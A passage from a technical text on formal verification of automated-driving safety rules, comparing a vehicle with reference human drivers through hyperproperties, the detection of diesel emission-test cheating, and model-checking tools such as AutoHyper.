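If the scenario has no fixed end, the strict reading loses its advantage, because refuting it requires a reference run that never collides. "Never collides" is a safety property, and *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) explains that a finite piece of a trace can always refute a violated safety property. But no finite piece can confirm this one, since a driver who has not collided for an hour may crash in the next minute. Any finite set of recordings could therefore continue so that the strict reading holds, which makes the strict reading a liveness hyperproperty as defined in *Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties* (2012).

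The better way to restore refutability is to end each scenario at a fixed time, late enough for the danger to have passed. One could instead require that the vehicle never collide sooner than the driver, which one can check when the vehicle crashes, but this is a different rule. At 7 metres, a driver with a delay of 0.8 seconds hits the car about 0.2 seconds after the automated vehicle does, so the vehicle would fail only because it crashed first.

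### When two runs share a scenario

So far "the same scenario" has meant that the other road users make exactly the same movements on both traces. This works for a car that keeps its speed whatever happens behind it, but human drivers usually react to the traffic around them.

Suppose the driver cutting in watches the mirror and steers back out of the way if the vehicle behind has not begun to brake within 0.7 seconds. At a gap of 7 metres, the quickest reference driver brakes after 0.5 seconds, and the other car stays in the lane. The automated vehicle has not braked by 0.7 seconds, so the other car swerves back. Nobody is hurt in either case. The two recordings differ from 0.7 seconds on, so under the old condition they do not belong to the same scenario and the formulas do not compare them. If an engineer instead replays the other car's movements from the reference run in front of the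 automated vehicle, the simulated vehicle crashes into a car whose driver would have steered out of the way.

When other road users react, the comparison should therefore require the same starting situation and the same reaction rule, rather than equal recordings. In this case the rule is "swerve back if nobody brakes within 0.7 seconds". Such a rule is a strategy, a function that assigns an action to each possible history of events. HyperLTL can quantify over traces but not over strategies, and the existence of two traces does not establish whether the other driver followed the same rule in both.

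Beutner and Finkbeiner (2024), in *Hyper Strategy Logic*, provide the missing quantifiers. Their logic, HyperSL, can apply one strategy in several plays and then compare the resulting paths within one formula. If a is the vehicle's rule, r a reference driver's rule and z the rule of everybody else, the core of the comparison becomes

( F collision(α) → F collision(ρ) ) [ α : (a, z), ρ : (r, z) ]

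The brackets mean that α is the path produced by a and z together, and ρ is the path produced by r and the same z. The prefix "for all z, for all r" gives the strict reading, and "for all z there is an r" gives the lenient one. A full formula would also have to restrict a and r to the rules that the actual vehicle and the reference driver follow, because the logic's quantifiers range over all strategies.

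However, no algorithm can check every HyperSL formula, even on finite models. Beutner and Finkbeiner identify a large part of the logic for which checking is decidable, but in that part the strategies fall into blocks that control separate paths. Here z controls both paths, so the formula appears to lie outside that part.

Beutner and Finkbeiner's earlier logic, from *On Alternating-Time Temporal Logic, Hyperproperties, and Strategy Sharing* (2023), is decidable on finite models and can force two agents to use the same strategy. The sharing applies within a single play, where both agents see the same combined history. If we ran the two worlds side by side and made the other drivers in both share one strategy, they would therefore take the same action at every moment, which would bring back equal recordings.

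A cruder solution works within HyperLTL. If the other drivers' rules come from a fixed family, the modeller can write each rule's parameters, such as the 0.7 seconds in the example, into every state. "The same scenario" then means the same starting situation and the same parameters, which two traces can share. If the parameters don't fully determine what the other drivers do in the model, two runs with the same parameters may still meet different traffic.

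Even the equal-rules condition credits the automated vehicle with the other driver's quick thinking, without which the vehicle in the example would have crashed. A human driver would benefit in the same way, so the comparison is fair, but a fleet that relies on others to get out of its way might well be unwelcome.

#### Where the scenario starts

All these conditions take the starting situation as given, including the speed at which the vehicle behind arrives. A careful driver might have seen traffic bunching up in the slower lane and slowed down beforehand. With a closing speed of 4 m/s instead of 6 m/s, a driver with a delay of d seconds needs 4d + 1.1 metres, so at 7 metres everyone who reacts within 1.48 seconds avoids the collision. That is nearly the whole range of reference drivers, and a vehicle that arrived too fast no longer appears to do as well as a fairly slow-reacting human.

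Starting the scenario half a minute earlier would let the reference driver choose the speed. However, the slower driver would then be further back when the other car changes lanes, so the gap would be different or there might be no cut-in. The longer the two runs go on before the danger arises, the less comparable they become. It seems more practical to start at the cut-in and limit the approach speed separately. That limit is a trace property, so checking it doesn't require a second run.

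#### How much detail counts

The description of a scenario also omits details, and de Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, tested how much this matters. They simulated 362 cut-ins from drone recordings of German motorways, each with ten different starting gaps and four driver models. They ran each simulation once with the other car's recorded movements and once with a simplified version, such as the constant speed that Regulation 157 assumes. They did the same for cars that leave the lane and cars that brake ahead. The choice of simplification significantly affected which simulations failed, and the size of the effect depended on the type of scenario, the driver model and the criterion for failure. Some alternatives came closer to the recordings than the regulation's description does.

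The illustrative cut-in shows the effect. If the other car brakes gently at 1 m/s² instead of keeping its speed, the quickest reference driver needs a gap of about 6.4 metres rather than 5.4 to avoid a collision. If an automated vehicle crashes when the gap is 6 metres, an investigator who assumes constant speed will conclude that this driver avoids the collision and that the vehicle is therefore at fault under the strict reading. When the car's actual braking is used, every reference run ends in a collision, so the vehicle is not at fault.

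### A driver with probabilities

Reaction times of 0.5 and 0.9 seconds count equally in a nondeterministic model, although one may be far rarer than the other. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, instead model the driver's reaction time with a log-normal distribution (a bell curve with a stretched right-hand tail), with a mean of 0.92 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.28 seconds. For a scenario with parameters x, they define C(x) as the probability that a skilled and attentive driver does not prevent the collision. In their case study, they treat a collision as reasonably preventable if C(x) is below 0.5.

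They simulate the same scenario repeatedly until they can tell with 99% certainty whether C(x) is above or below 0.5. This takes at least seven runs, because seven identical outcomes in a row would have a chance of only 1 in 128 if C(x) were exactly 0.5. If C(x) is too close to 0.5 to tell, they stop after 100 runs. In cut-ins, they find that every collision is reasonably preventable if the driver is travelling at 10 m/s and the gap is more than 20 metres. At 50 m/s, they find that collisions are not reasonably preventable over a large range of gaps and speed differences.

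Putting their reaction times into the illustrative cut-in gives the following.

| Gap | Reference runs that collide | Reasonably preventable? | Vehicle with a 1.0 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 m | 68% | no | collides, excused |
| 8 m | 42% | yes | collides, fails |
| 9 m | 23% | yes | avoids |

The dividing line is at 7.7 metres, which a driver with the median delay of 0.88 seconds can just manage. An automated vehicle passes if its delay is no longer than 0.88 seconds. The vehicle with a 1.0-second delay fails, although it meets the lenient reading with the original range of delays.

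This is a third kind of requirement, which cannot be written with the same quantifiers as the strict and lenient readings. A log-normal reaction time can be arbitrarily short or arbitrarily long, though very rarely. If we considered only which reaction times are possible, the vehicle would be allowed almost no delay under the strict reading and would be excused at any gap under the lenient one. A hyperproperty, as Clarkson and Schneider define it, depends only on which traces a system can produce, so two drivers with the same possible traces must get the same verdict. But C(x) differs between two such drivers if one reacts quickly nine times out of ten and the other only once in ten.

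The threshold is also a policy choice. Near 0, a vehicle is excused if even a small share of human runs collide, much as in the lenient reading, while near 1 it is excused only if almost all of them do, as in the strict reading. At 0.5, a vehicle that crashes every time at 7 metres passes, even though about a third of human runs avoid that crash. It would fail if it were required to collide no more often than the human in each scenario, since it collides in 100% of runs and the human in 68%.

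De Gelder and Op den Camp also offer a benchmark for whole categories of scenarios. They estimate that their driver fails to avoid a collision in about 0.2% of cut-ins, given the mix of gaps and speeds they recorded over 63 hours on Dutch roads. Because this figure is an average, good results in some scenarios can offset avoidable crashes in others, and they leave open whether authorities and the public would accept that. They think comparing scenario by scenario may be more intuitive, but worry that meeting that requirement could take so long that it would delay vehicles that would already make traffic safer overall.

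### Which reading the regulations suggest

The original paragraph 5.1.1 of Regulation 157 banned collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". "Preventable" alone suggests the strict reading, since one successful run shows that prevention was possible. De Gelder and Op den Camp take "reasonably" to modify both adjectives. A criterion based on probability then fits better, because a collision that only one driver in a thousand avoids is preventable but hardly reasonably preventable.

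The current wording of that paragraph covers collisions that the vehicle can safely avoid without causing another. It closely resembles one of the five "common sense" rules that Sogokon and colleagues list for Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Both depend on what the vehicle itself can do, which resembles the strict reading with every physically possible run allowed.

Two other rules are naturally read as being about averages. The rules of 2026 require a system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful driver, and people usually judge a driver's safety over many journeys. European Union Regulation 2022/1426 sets its target as a rate of accidents per hour, according to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023).

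Paragraph 5.2.7 of Regulation 157 is the hardest to classify. It refers to the level at which a competent and careful driver "could minimize the risks", and "could" suggests the strict reading. But we don't normally say that a darts player can hit the bullseye if she hits it only once in twenty throws. Ability implies some reliability, so the strict reading is plausible only if the model leaves out lucky runs. "A driver", in the singular, also fits one consistent person better than a combination of Anna's reactions and Ben's brakes. Neither formula accounts for the smaller risk of a slower impact. At 7 metres the automated vehicle hits the car more gently than the slowest driver does, but both count as colliding.

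A regulator could settle most of this by publishing both the reading and a range of reaction times. For instance, dropping the quickest and slowest tenths of de Gelder and Op den Camp's reaction times leaves a range of 0.60 to 1.29 seconds. The strict reading would then allow an automated vehicle 0.60 seconds and the lenient reading 1.29 seconds, so whether the 1.0-second vehicle passes would still depend on the reading.

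## Diesel emission tests: a forall-exists comparison applied to real cars

Pedro D'Argenio, Sebastian Biewer, Holger Hermanns, Bernd Finkbeiner and colleagues developed a forall-exists requirement that some of them later tested on a real car. Although it concerns exhaust gases rather than collisions, part of it closely resembles the lenient reading, under which a result is acceptable if some possible reference run has about the same result.

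Their work responds to the diesel emissions scandal of 2015. At that time the European Union measured a new car's emissions on a single speed profile, the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), which a driver followed for 1,180 seconds on rollers in a laboratory. Because the rules fixed every detail in advance, software could easily recognise the test. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) reports that, over more than ten years, manufacturers sold millions of cars that cleaned their exhaust properly only under test conditions. The group calls hidden functions that work against the user or society "software doping".

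A limit on emissions during the NEDC, the certified cycle, is a trace property, and the doped cars met it. Applying the same limit to every drive would be unfair, since any car emits more on a steep mountain road. The group instead requires that a car's emissions on a drive similar to the NEDC be similar to the same car's emissions on the NEDC.

### Robust cleanness

D'Argenio, Barthe and colleagues (2017), in *Is your software on dope?*, call software that meets this requirement robustly clean. The definition relies on a contract with five parts, given here with the values from the later test on a real car:

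- the reference drives, in this case the NEDC;
- a distance between two drives, here the difference in speed at the same second;
- an input tolerance of 15 km/h, which limits how far a drive may stray from the reference and still count;
- a distance between two emission records, here the difference in nitrogen oxides (NOx) per kilometre since the engine started;
- an output tolerance of 180 mg/km.

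The emissions on a drive must stay within the output tolerance of those on the reference drive for as long as the speeds have stayed within the input tolerance. Once the speeds differ by more than that, the contract requires nothing more of the car, even if they later come together again. The comparison has to be made moment by moment, because if it covered only complete drives, a burst of speed in the last minute would excuse excessive emissions in the first.

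A toy model from the same paper illustrates the definition. The throttle can take any value up to 2, but the laboratory test uses only values up to 1. Emissions are throttle³ / (2 × dose), where the dose is the amount of cleaning fluid the software injects. Honest software always injects a dose of throttle², so emissions are half the throttle value. Doped software does the same for throttle values up to 1, but above 1 it injects a dose equal to the throttle value, so emissions become throttle²/2. The two programs behave identically in the laboratory, where emissions never exceed 0.5. At full throttle, the honest program emits 1 and the doped one emits 2. With an input tolerance of 2 and an output tolerance of 1, the honest program is robustly clean and the doped one is not.

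A fixed output tolerance allows small cheats. If this car never went above a throttle of 1.1, the doped program would emit at most 0.605 and pass. D'Argenio and colleagues therefore also define a variant in which the permitted difference in emissions depends on the distance between the drives. If the permitted difference is half the distance, emissions at a throttle of 1.1 may differ from those at 1 by at most 0.05. The doped program's emissions differ by 0.105, so it fails.

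### Why the formula needs "there is"

A real car's emissions vary when it repeats a drive, so a more realistic version of the toy model lets them differ by up to 10% either way. Each drive then has a set of possible results, and the contract needs a distance between sets.

Suppose a car can emit anything from 160 to 200 mg/km on the reference drive and from 180 to 300 mg/km on a similar drive. There are several ways to measure how far apart these ranges are.

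| Distance used | Reference drive and similar drive | Reference drive and itself |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two closest results | 0 | 0 |
| Between the two furthest results | 140 | 40 |
| Hausdorff distance | 100 | 0 |

Comparing the closest results would hide a car that switches off its emission cleaning some of the time. Comparing the furthest results would count a compliant car's natural variation against it, even when a drive is compared with itself. D'Argenio and colleagues avoid both problems by using the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any result in either set to the nearest result in the other. Here that is the distance between 300 and its nearest counterpart, 200.

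The Hausdorff distance is within the tolerance if two conditions hold. For every possible result on the reference drive there must be a result on the similar drive within the tolerance, and for every possible result on the similar drive there must be one on the reference drive. In HyperLTL the second condition is

∀π. ∀π′. ∃π″. reference(π) → ( G same-drive(π, π″) ∧ ( close-emissions(π″, π′) W ¬close-drives(π″, π′) ) )

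Here π is a run of the reference drive, π′ is a run of any drive, and π″ repeats the reference drive, possibly with different emissions. The operator W ("weak until") means that the emissions on π″ and π′ must stay close until the drives stop being close, or forever if they never do.

This is essentially the lenient reading with tolerances added. The first condition would make no sense for collisions, because it would require the automated vehicle to be able to crash wherever the reference driver can. The distance between emission records is also symmetric, so a car that emitted 200 mg/km on the NEDC and nothing on a similar drive would violate the contract. A driving requirement should penalise only results worse than the reference.

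*On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2025) describes complete automatic checks of formulas that mix forall and exists quantifiers as infeasible in practice. D'Argenio and colleagues used a model checker that did not accept such formulas, so they rewrote the formulas by hand. For the honest program, they proved the stronger claim that any two close drives have close emissions, whichever of its possible results each drive produces.

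### Turning the definition into a test

Outsiders usually have no access to a car's software. Biewer, D'Argenio and Hermanns (2019), in *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems*, therefore test the finished car from the outside:

1. They record the car's speed and emissions on the reference cycle.
2. From this recording and the contract, they construct a model that allows every result the contract permits on any drive.
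3. They choose a new drive close to the reference, and a human driver follows it as well as possible.
4. They check the drive as it actually went, and the car fails if its emissions are not among those that the model allows.

The contract must be consistent. If it had two reference cycles with emissions of 100 and 500 mg/km, and a third drive was within 15 km/h of both, no result on that drive could be within 180 mg/km of both figures. Every car would then violate the contract, so testing would be pointless.

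Biewer and colleagues prove that a robustly clean car passes every test of this kind, so a failed test shows the car violates the contract. But a car that passed all possible tests might still violate it, because the tests check only that each observed result has a counterpart on the reference drive. Checking the other condition would require knowing every result the car could produce on the new drive, and each test shows only one.

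The theorem also assumes that the model of the reference cycle contains everything the car can do on that cycle. Without this assumption, a failure would not be conclusive, because an unobserved reference run might match the bad result, as with the lenient reading.

### The results for a Nissan van

The test vehicle was a Nissan NV200 Evalia with a 110-horsepower Renault diesel engine, certified to the Euro 6 standard using the NEDC. The car reduces NOx by feeding some of the exhaust back into the engine through a software-controlled valve. This can lower performance, especially at higher speeds, so a manufacturer might be tempted to do less of it outside the test.

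Biewer and colleagues report two variations on the NEDC. PowerNEDC raises the acceleration at four points from 0.94 m/s² to 1.5 m/s². SineNEDC varies the speed by up to 5 km/h above and below the NEDC profile, in waves about 12.6 seconds long. They put the van on rollers and attached a portable device to measure its emissions.

| | NEDC | PowerNEDC | SineNEDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest difference in speed from the NEDC drive | – | under 15 km/h | under 14 km/h |
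| Carbon dioxide | 189 g/km | 186 g/km | 182 g/km |
| NOx | 180 mg/km | 204 mg/km | 584 mg/km |
| Difference in NOx from the NEDC drive | – | 24 mg/km | 404 mg/km |
| Verdict | reference | pass | fail |

The van emitted more than three times as much NOx on SineNEDC as on the NEDC. Its carbon dioxide emissions suggest that it did not burn more fuel. The researchers chose the output tolerance themselves, but any tolerance below 404 mg/km would have led to the same result.

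Biewer and colleagues used a single recording as their model of the reference cycle. The failure would be a false alarm only if the van could emit at least 404 mg/km on the NEDC itself, more than twice the measured amount. That seems unlikely, though repeating the NEDC a few times would have made the result more convincing. The NEDC measurement also disagreed with the van's data sheet, which they attributed to a lack of calibration and of the manufacturer's usual optimisations.

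The comparison does not settle whether the manufacturer cheated. The distance between drives depends only on speed, but the waves in SineNEDC repeatedly add as much as 0.7 m/s² of acceleration, and an honestly designed engine might also emit more when its load keeps changing. D'Argenio and colleagues acknowledge that intention is very hard to establish. Their example is an iPhone update that disabled phones after unauthorised repairs, which looked deliberate but turned out to be a software glitch.

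### Drivers who are a few seconds late

A human driver cannot follow a speed profile exactly. At 1.5 m/s² a car gains 5.4 km/h every second, so a driver who starts to accelerate three seconds late soon falls 16 km/h behind the profile. That exceeds the input tolerance, so the contract no longer applies, and a doped car could escape detection because of a small delay.

In *Conformance Relations and Hyperproperties for Doping Detection in Time and Space*, Biewer, Dimitrova and colleagues (2020) solve this by adding a tolerance in time. In the simplest version, two drives are close if every moment of one can be matched to a moment of the other, within a set number of seconds, at which the speeds are close. The same rule applies to emissions. But this version ignores the order of events, so a car could pass even if its emissions fell when they should have risen and rose shortly afterwards when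 they should have fallen. A stricter version requires the matched moments to be in the same order. Another accounts for the driver's delay in working out when the emissions should occur.

A larger time tolerance when comparing drives makes the requirement stricter, because the car has to behave consistently across more pairs of drives. The requirement is easier to meet when the tolerance for emissions is larger.

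Ordinary HyperLTL compares traces in lock-step (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2025, *Verifying Asynchronous Hyperproperties in Reactive Systems*), so Biewer, Dimitrova and colleagues developed a logic that can compare traces at different moments. They also redesigned the experiments to follow the official procedure, with a controlled temperature and a preparatory drive followed by 6 to 36 hours of cooling. They report much more decisive evidence than before, including a case of doping that the original definition misses.

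The choice of drives still matters, because a test can expose a doped car only on a drive that triggers the hidden behaviour. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* therefore combines the doping tests with probabilistic falsification, a partly random search for inputs that violate a requirement.

### From emissions to collisions

The most direct use of this method for automated vehicles would be to detect the same kind of cheating. If an approval authority always used the same few cut-ins, a manufacturer could tune the vehicle to them. The authority could check for this by varying the gaps and speeds slightly and seeing whether the vehicle still brakes at about the same time. As in the emission tests, it would compare the results with the vehicle's own behaviour in the official test.

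It also makes sense to judge the test as it actually went, because the other car never cuts in at exactly the planned gap on a test track. If the reference driver is given by formulas, the recorded gap can go straight into the calculation without an input tolerance. Some tolerance is needed with human reference drivers, since no two cut-ins on the track are identical.

Tolerances are harder to apply to collisions than to emissions, because a few centimetres can decide whether there is a crash, while a few extra milligrams of NOx rarely matter. In the illustrative cut-in, the automated vehicle avoids the collision at a gap of 8.5 metres but not at 8.3. Suppose we record a collision as 1 and no collision as 0. With an output tolerance below 1, the vehicle fails if the contract compares these two gaps. Any other vehicle would fail a similar comparison around its own limit, because even one that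 brakes instantly needs some room. With an output tolerance of 1 or more, no vehicle could fail.

One could measure something that varies by degrees, such as the speed of the impact. In the cut-in, this speed rises gradually, from zero at 8.4 metres to 1.2 m/s at 8.3 metres, but at a junction it can jump. There is no impact if a crossing car just clears the vehicle's path, while a fraction of a second's delay may mean a collision at full speed. The smallest distance between the two vehicles changes smoothly in both situations. But a tolerance of 20 centimetres on that distance would treat a near miss by 10 centimetres like a collision, and the comparative requirement is meant to distinguish the two.

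A tolerance on the scenario fits better. For example, the rule could require the vehicle to avoid a collision only if the reference driver would have avoided it even with half a metre less room. In the cut-in, the quickest reference driver needs 5.4 metres, so under the strict reading the vehicle would have to avoid a collision at every gap of 5.9 metres or more. Small measurement errors could then no longer make a vehicle that matches the driver fail, but the rule would also pass a vehicle that needs up to half a metre more room than the driver.

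## Finite-state model checking with AutoHyper

A model checker can examine every run of the illustrative cut-in once time, distance and speed are measured in whole steps. Suppose a tick lasts 0.1 seconds, a cell of road is 7.5 centimetres long, and the closing speed changes in steps of 0.75 m/s. A car with a closing speed of one step then closes the gap by one cell per tick. The starting speed of 6 m/s is eight steps, and braking at 7.5 m/s² reduces it by one step per tick.

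Each state of this model consists of the gap, the closing speed and the remaining delay in ticks. On each tick, the gap shrinks by one cell for each step of closing speed. Then the remaining delay drops by one tick or, if no delay is left, the closing speed drops by one step. If the gap would fall below zero, the run enters a crash state and stays there. Once the closing speed reaches zero, the state no longer changes. Starting gaps range from 1 cell to 160 cells (12 metres). The automated vehicle starts every run with a delay of 10 ticks, while the reference driver can start with any delay from 5 to 15 ticks.

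A car with a delay of n ticks travels 8n cells during the delay and another 8 + 7 + … + 1 = 36 cells while braking.

| | Delay | Gap needed on the grid | Exact gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickest reference run | 5 ticks | 76 cells (5.7 m) | 5.4 m |
| Automated vehicle | 10 ticks | 116 cells (8.7 m) | 8.4 m |
| Slowest reference run | 15 ticks | 156 cells (11.7 m) | 11.4 m |

The grid adds 0.3 metres to every row because the model applies the speed at the start of a tick to the whole tick.

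The reference driver has 161 possible gaps (including zero), 9 speeds and 16 remaining delays, which makes 23,184 combinations. Most of them never occur, because the driver stays at full speed until the delay is over. The reference driver has 3,220 reachable states and the automated vehicle has 1,775, including the crash state in both counts.

### The strict reading: a search for one bad pair

To check the strict reading, we run the two models side by side as a product system and search for a pair of states in which the vehicle has crashed and the reference driver has reached a closing speed of zero without crashing. There are 5.7 million pairs, but few can arise because the two cars start with the same gap and share a clock. With 160 starting gaps, 11 delays and at most 23 ticks before everything has settled, the search visits at most 42,240 pairs.

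The search finds bad pairs. From a gap of 93 cells, about 7 metres, the vehicle crashes on tick 12, while the quickest driver matches the other car's speed on tick 13 with 17 cells to spare. In all, 120 of the 1,760 combinations of gap and delay end this way, so the vehicle fails the strict reading. For a vehicle with a delay of 5 ticks, the search would find no bad pair. That would prove the strict reading for this model, because the search covers every run.

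### The lenient reading: why "there is" costs more

The same search cannot check the lenient reading, because the vehicle fails it only if all the driver's runs from the same gap escape, and a single pair of runs cannot show that.

"There is" is easy to express with a nondeterministic automaton, which accepts an input if at least one of its possible sequences of moves succeeds. "For all" has to be rewritten with two negations. The strict reading becomes "there are no α and ρ that violate the condition", and the condition is easy to negate because it is a short formula. The lenient reading becomes "there is no α for which no ρ meets the condition". Here the inner negation applies to an automaton that already contains the whole model of the reference driver.

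AutoHyper, the model checker that Beutner and Finkbeiner developed, was the first complete tool for HyperLTL formulas with any sequence of quantifiers. It checks the lenient reading in three steps:

1. It translates the condition after the quantifiers into a Büchi automaton. This is a finite machine that reads infinite traces and accepts one if some sequence of moves passes through an accepting state infinitely often. Here it reads a vehicle trace and a driver trace together, and it needs only a handful of states to keep track of who has crashed.
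2. It combines this automaton with the driver model. The result, B, reads only the vehicle's trace and picks a driver run as it goes along. B accepts exactly those vehicle traces for which a suitable driver run exists, and its size grows only in proportion to the driver model.
3. It checks that B accepts every trace the vehicle can produce. This is called a language inclusion test.

The exponential growth occurs in the third step. B accepts a trace if any sequence of moves succeeds, so to establish that B rejects a trace, a checker has to follow all the sequences at once, keeping track of the set of states that B could be in. An automaton with n states has 2ⁿ such sets. For the 3,220 states of the driver model alone, that number has 970 digits. The construction is even more complicated for infinite traces.

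One could build the complement of B, an automaton that accepts exactly what B rejects, and check whether it accepts any vehicle trace. For the outermost change of quantifier, AutoHyper instead calls a separate inclusion checker, which can often decide inclusion without building the whole complement, although its worst case is no better.

The cut-in is an easy case. Once B has read the starting gap, the driver can be in at most 11 states, one for each delay. There are 160 starting gaps and at most 24 moments to consider in each run, so a checker that builds only the sets of states it reaches would build at most 3,840. It would find that the lenient reading holds, because the vehicle crashes only at starting gaps of 115 cells or less, where the slowest driver crashes too. A vehicle with a delay of 16 ticks would fail at the five largest starting gaps, 156 to 160 cells.

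The number of sets stays small here because nothing unexpected happens after the start. If the other car could brake or swerve on any tick, the vehicle's trace could have many more histories, and each could leave a different set of states for the driver.

### How the cost grows

Worst-case complexity describes how the required computation grows, separately for the number of states and the length of the formula. Beutner and Finkbeiner compare the following cases. The last row is the game method described later, which needs less computation but is incomplete.

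| Problem | Growth with the number of states | Growth with the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Forall-forall, such as the strict reading | NL-complete | PSPACE-complete, as for LTL |
| Forall-exists, such as the lenient reading | PSPACE-complete | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Forall-exists, by the game method | PTIME-complete | 2-EXPTIME-complete |

NL problems need memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input size, and they can be solved in polynomial time. PSPACE allows polynomial memory, and all known methods for its hardest problems may take exponential time. EXPSPACE allows exponential memory. PTIME means polynomial time, and 2-EXPTIME means time that grows like an exponential of an exponential. "Complete" means that a problem is as hard as any in its class, so a better program cannot remove the worst case unless the classes turn out to be equal.

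Each further switch between "for all" and "there is" adds another exponential to both columns, so requirements with many switches are generally infeasible to check. The lenient reading has only one switch, and its formula is short, so the number of states matters most. A second car with its own gap and speed could multiply that number by up to 161 × 9 = 1,449.

These results all concern model checking, which tests whether a given system meets a formula. Satisfiability is the separate problem of whether any set of traces could meet the formula. A regulator would need to solve it to find out whether a requirement contradicts itself before anyone has built a vehicle. No algorithm can decide satisfiability for every forall-exists formula, but checking a given vehicle against a given driver model remains decidable.

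### What AutoHyper has managed

Beutner and Finkbeiner tested AutoHyper on a laptop with problems from earlier papers. They ran it with five different inclusion checkers and compared it with HyperQB, a bounded model checker, which examines runs only up to a chosen length. These are some of the results, in seconds.

| Problem | Quantifiers | States | AutoHyper, default checker | AutoHyper, fastest checker | HyperQB |
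|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSRF, a web attack | ∀∀ | 3,434 | 0.8 | none needed | 14.7 |
| SNARK, a shared queue | ∀∃ | 4,914 and 548 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 75.1 |
| An information-flow test | ∀∃ | 876 | over 120 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| NonDet2, a small test model | ∀∃ | 33 | over 120 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Shortest robot path, 60 × 60 grid | ∃∀ | 404 | 38.7 | 38.7 | over 300 |
| Robust robot path, 60 × 60 grid | ∃∀ | 1,852 | over 300 | 52.6 | over 300 |

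The number of states is a poor guide to how hard a problem is. The default checker handled a model with 4,914 states but failed on one with 33, which another checker solved in 0.3 seconds. Each of the five checkers ran out of time on at least one problem, but for every problem at least one of them finished. It is therefore worth trying several checkers when using AutoHyper on a driving requirement.

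The current version is also much faster than the first on models with numeric variables. In the cut-in, the condition "both runs start with the same gap" compares two numbers, each with 160 possible values. The first version would have written this out as 160 cases before starting. The current one fills in the driver's gap as it builds B, which leaves simpler conditions such as "the vehicle's gap is 93". This change cut the time for the CSRF problem from over two minutes to 0.8 seconds.

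AutoHyper did less well in independent tests. In *OmegaHyper*, Pacheco (2026) tested six tools on 120 problems, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. One group of problems involves checking that a program does not reveal a secret PIN, which is a forall-exists requirement. AutoHyper took 12 seconds for a two-bit PIN but failed to decide the three-bit case, whose model has 9,342 states when written out in full.

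Pacheco's own tool, OmegaHyper, took 0.7 seconds. It is a reworked AutoHyper that keeps variables that never change during a run, such as the PIN, out of the states until it needs them. This would also suit driving models in which each state records the rule that the other drivers follow, such as how long one of them waits before swerving back. But the final check still goes through the values of these variables, so it takes a lot of computation when there are many values.

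OmegaHyper decided 113 of the 120 problems, including 22 that neither AutoHyper nor an earlier modification of it could decide. Of the remaining seven, bounded tools solved four because each had a short trace that settled it. No tool decided the other three, which were requirements that hold for systems whose combined models have between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ states.

Most safety proofs require showing that no such trace exists, which bounded tools usually cannot do. Of the 37 problems that OmegaHyper decided and the bounded tools did not, 34 needed such a proof. However, Pacheco notes that HyperQB is conclusive either way if the system halts within the chosen length. Every run of the cut-in has settled after 23 ticks, so a bounded check of that length could also decide the lenient reading.

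None of these problems is a traffic scenario. The cut-in grid is about the size of models AutoHyper has handled, and its sets are small, so it would probably be among the easier problems. Only two of Pacheco's 120 problems have more than one change of quantifier, so there is little evidence about requirements with several.

### Choosing the driver's run step by step

A method that needs less computation treats "for all α there is a ρ" as a game between two players. On each tick, the refuter extends the vehicle's trace, including the movements of the other cars, and then the verifier extends the reference driver's trace. The verifier wins if the resulting pair of traces meets the condition. If the verifier has a strategy that wins against every refuter, the requirement holds, because the strategy produces a suitable driver trace for every vehicle trace.

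In the lenient reading, when the vehicle crashes, the verifier needs a reference run that also crashes, since only that excuses the vehicle. On the cut-in grid, a single strategy is enough, which is to copy the starting gap and always choose a delay of 15 ticks. This delay gives the slowest driver, who crashes wherever any other driver does, so no later event can make the choice wrong. Fixing the delay removes "there is" from the formula, and a plain search of at most 3,840 pairs can then decide whether the formula holds.

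Earlier tools worked only with such fixed choices. According to *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (2025), MCHyper, the first tool to handle models of any complexity, needs the user to supply a witness for each "there is". An approval authority might like this arrangement, because the manufacturer would have to find a strategy and the authority would only have to check it, which is usually much easier.

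The worst driver can differ between scenarios. Whether Anna or Ben is worse depends on the closing speed, but the first state includes that speed, so the verifier can use it to choose between them. The method can fail only when the right choice depends on something that happens later.

#### A case where the game fails

Suppose that the reference driver is in the middle lane of a motorway and sees trouble ahead. On the first tick, the driver must either brake and stay in the lane or swerve into the left lane, and can't change course after that. On the second tick, either a car from the right-hand lane cuts into the middle lane or a car on the far left moves into the left lane. The automated vehicle has stopped steering halfway and straddles the marking between the middle and left lanes, so whichever car moves hits it.

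| | Right-hand car moves | Left-hand car moves |
|---|---|---|
| Reference driver brakes | collision | no collision |
| Reference driver swerves | no collision | collision |
| Automated vehicle | collision | collision |

The lenient reading holds because, whichever car moves, one of the driver's two runs ends in a collision, which excuses the vehicle's collision. The verifier still loses the game, because it sees α only up to the current tick, while the lenient reading lets us choose ρ after seeing all of α. If the verifier makes the driver brake, the refuter moves the left-hand car, and if the verifier makes the driver swerve, the refuter moves the right-hand car. In both cases the driver avoids a collision and the vehicle does not.

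Failing to find a winning strategy therefore doesn't show that the requirement is false. Beutner and Finkbeiner used AutoHyper to measure how often the game method misses a true requirement. In a set of randomly generated models and formulas, the requirement held in 61.1% of cases and the method proved it in 60.4%, so it missed about one true requirement in 90. Results on random formulas may not apply well to traffic, though, where people often have to commit themselves before they know what others will do.

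In the same experiments, the game method was not faster, although in theory it copes better with large systems. The program used to solve the games always built the entire game, whose size can grow with the square of the number of states. The inclusion checkers had been optimised much more.

#### Prophecy variables

On the first tick of the motorway example, the verifier doesn't know whether the right-hand car is about to move. A prophecy variable provides this information. It is an extra yes-or-no variable in the model that indicates whether the refuter's future moves will have a certain property. The verifier makes the driver brake if the value is yes and swerve if it is no. The driver now collides in both cases, so the verifier wins.

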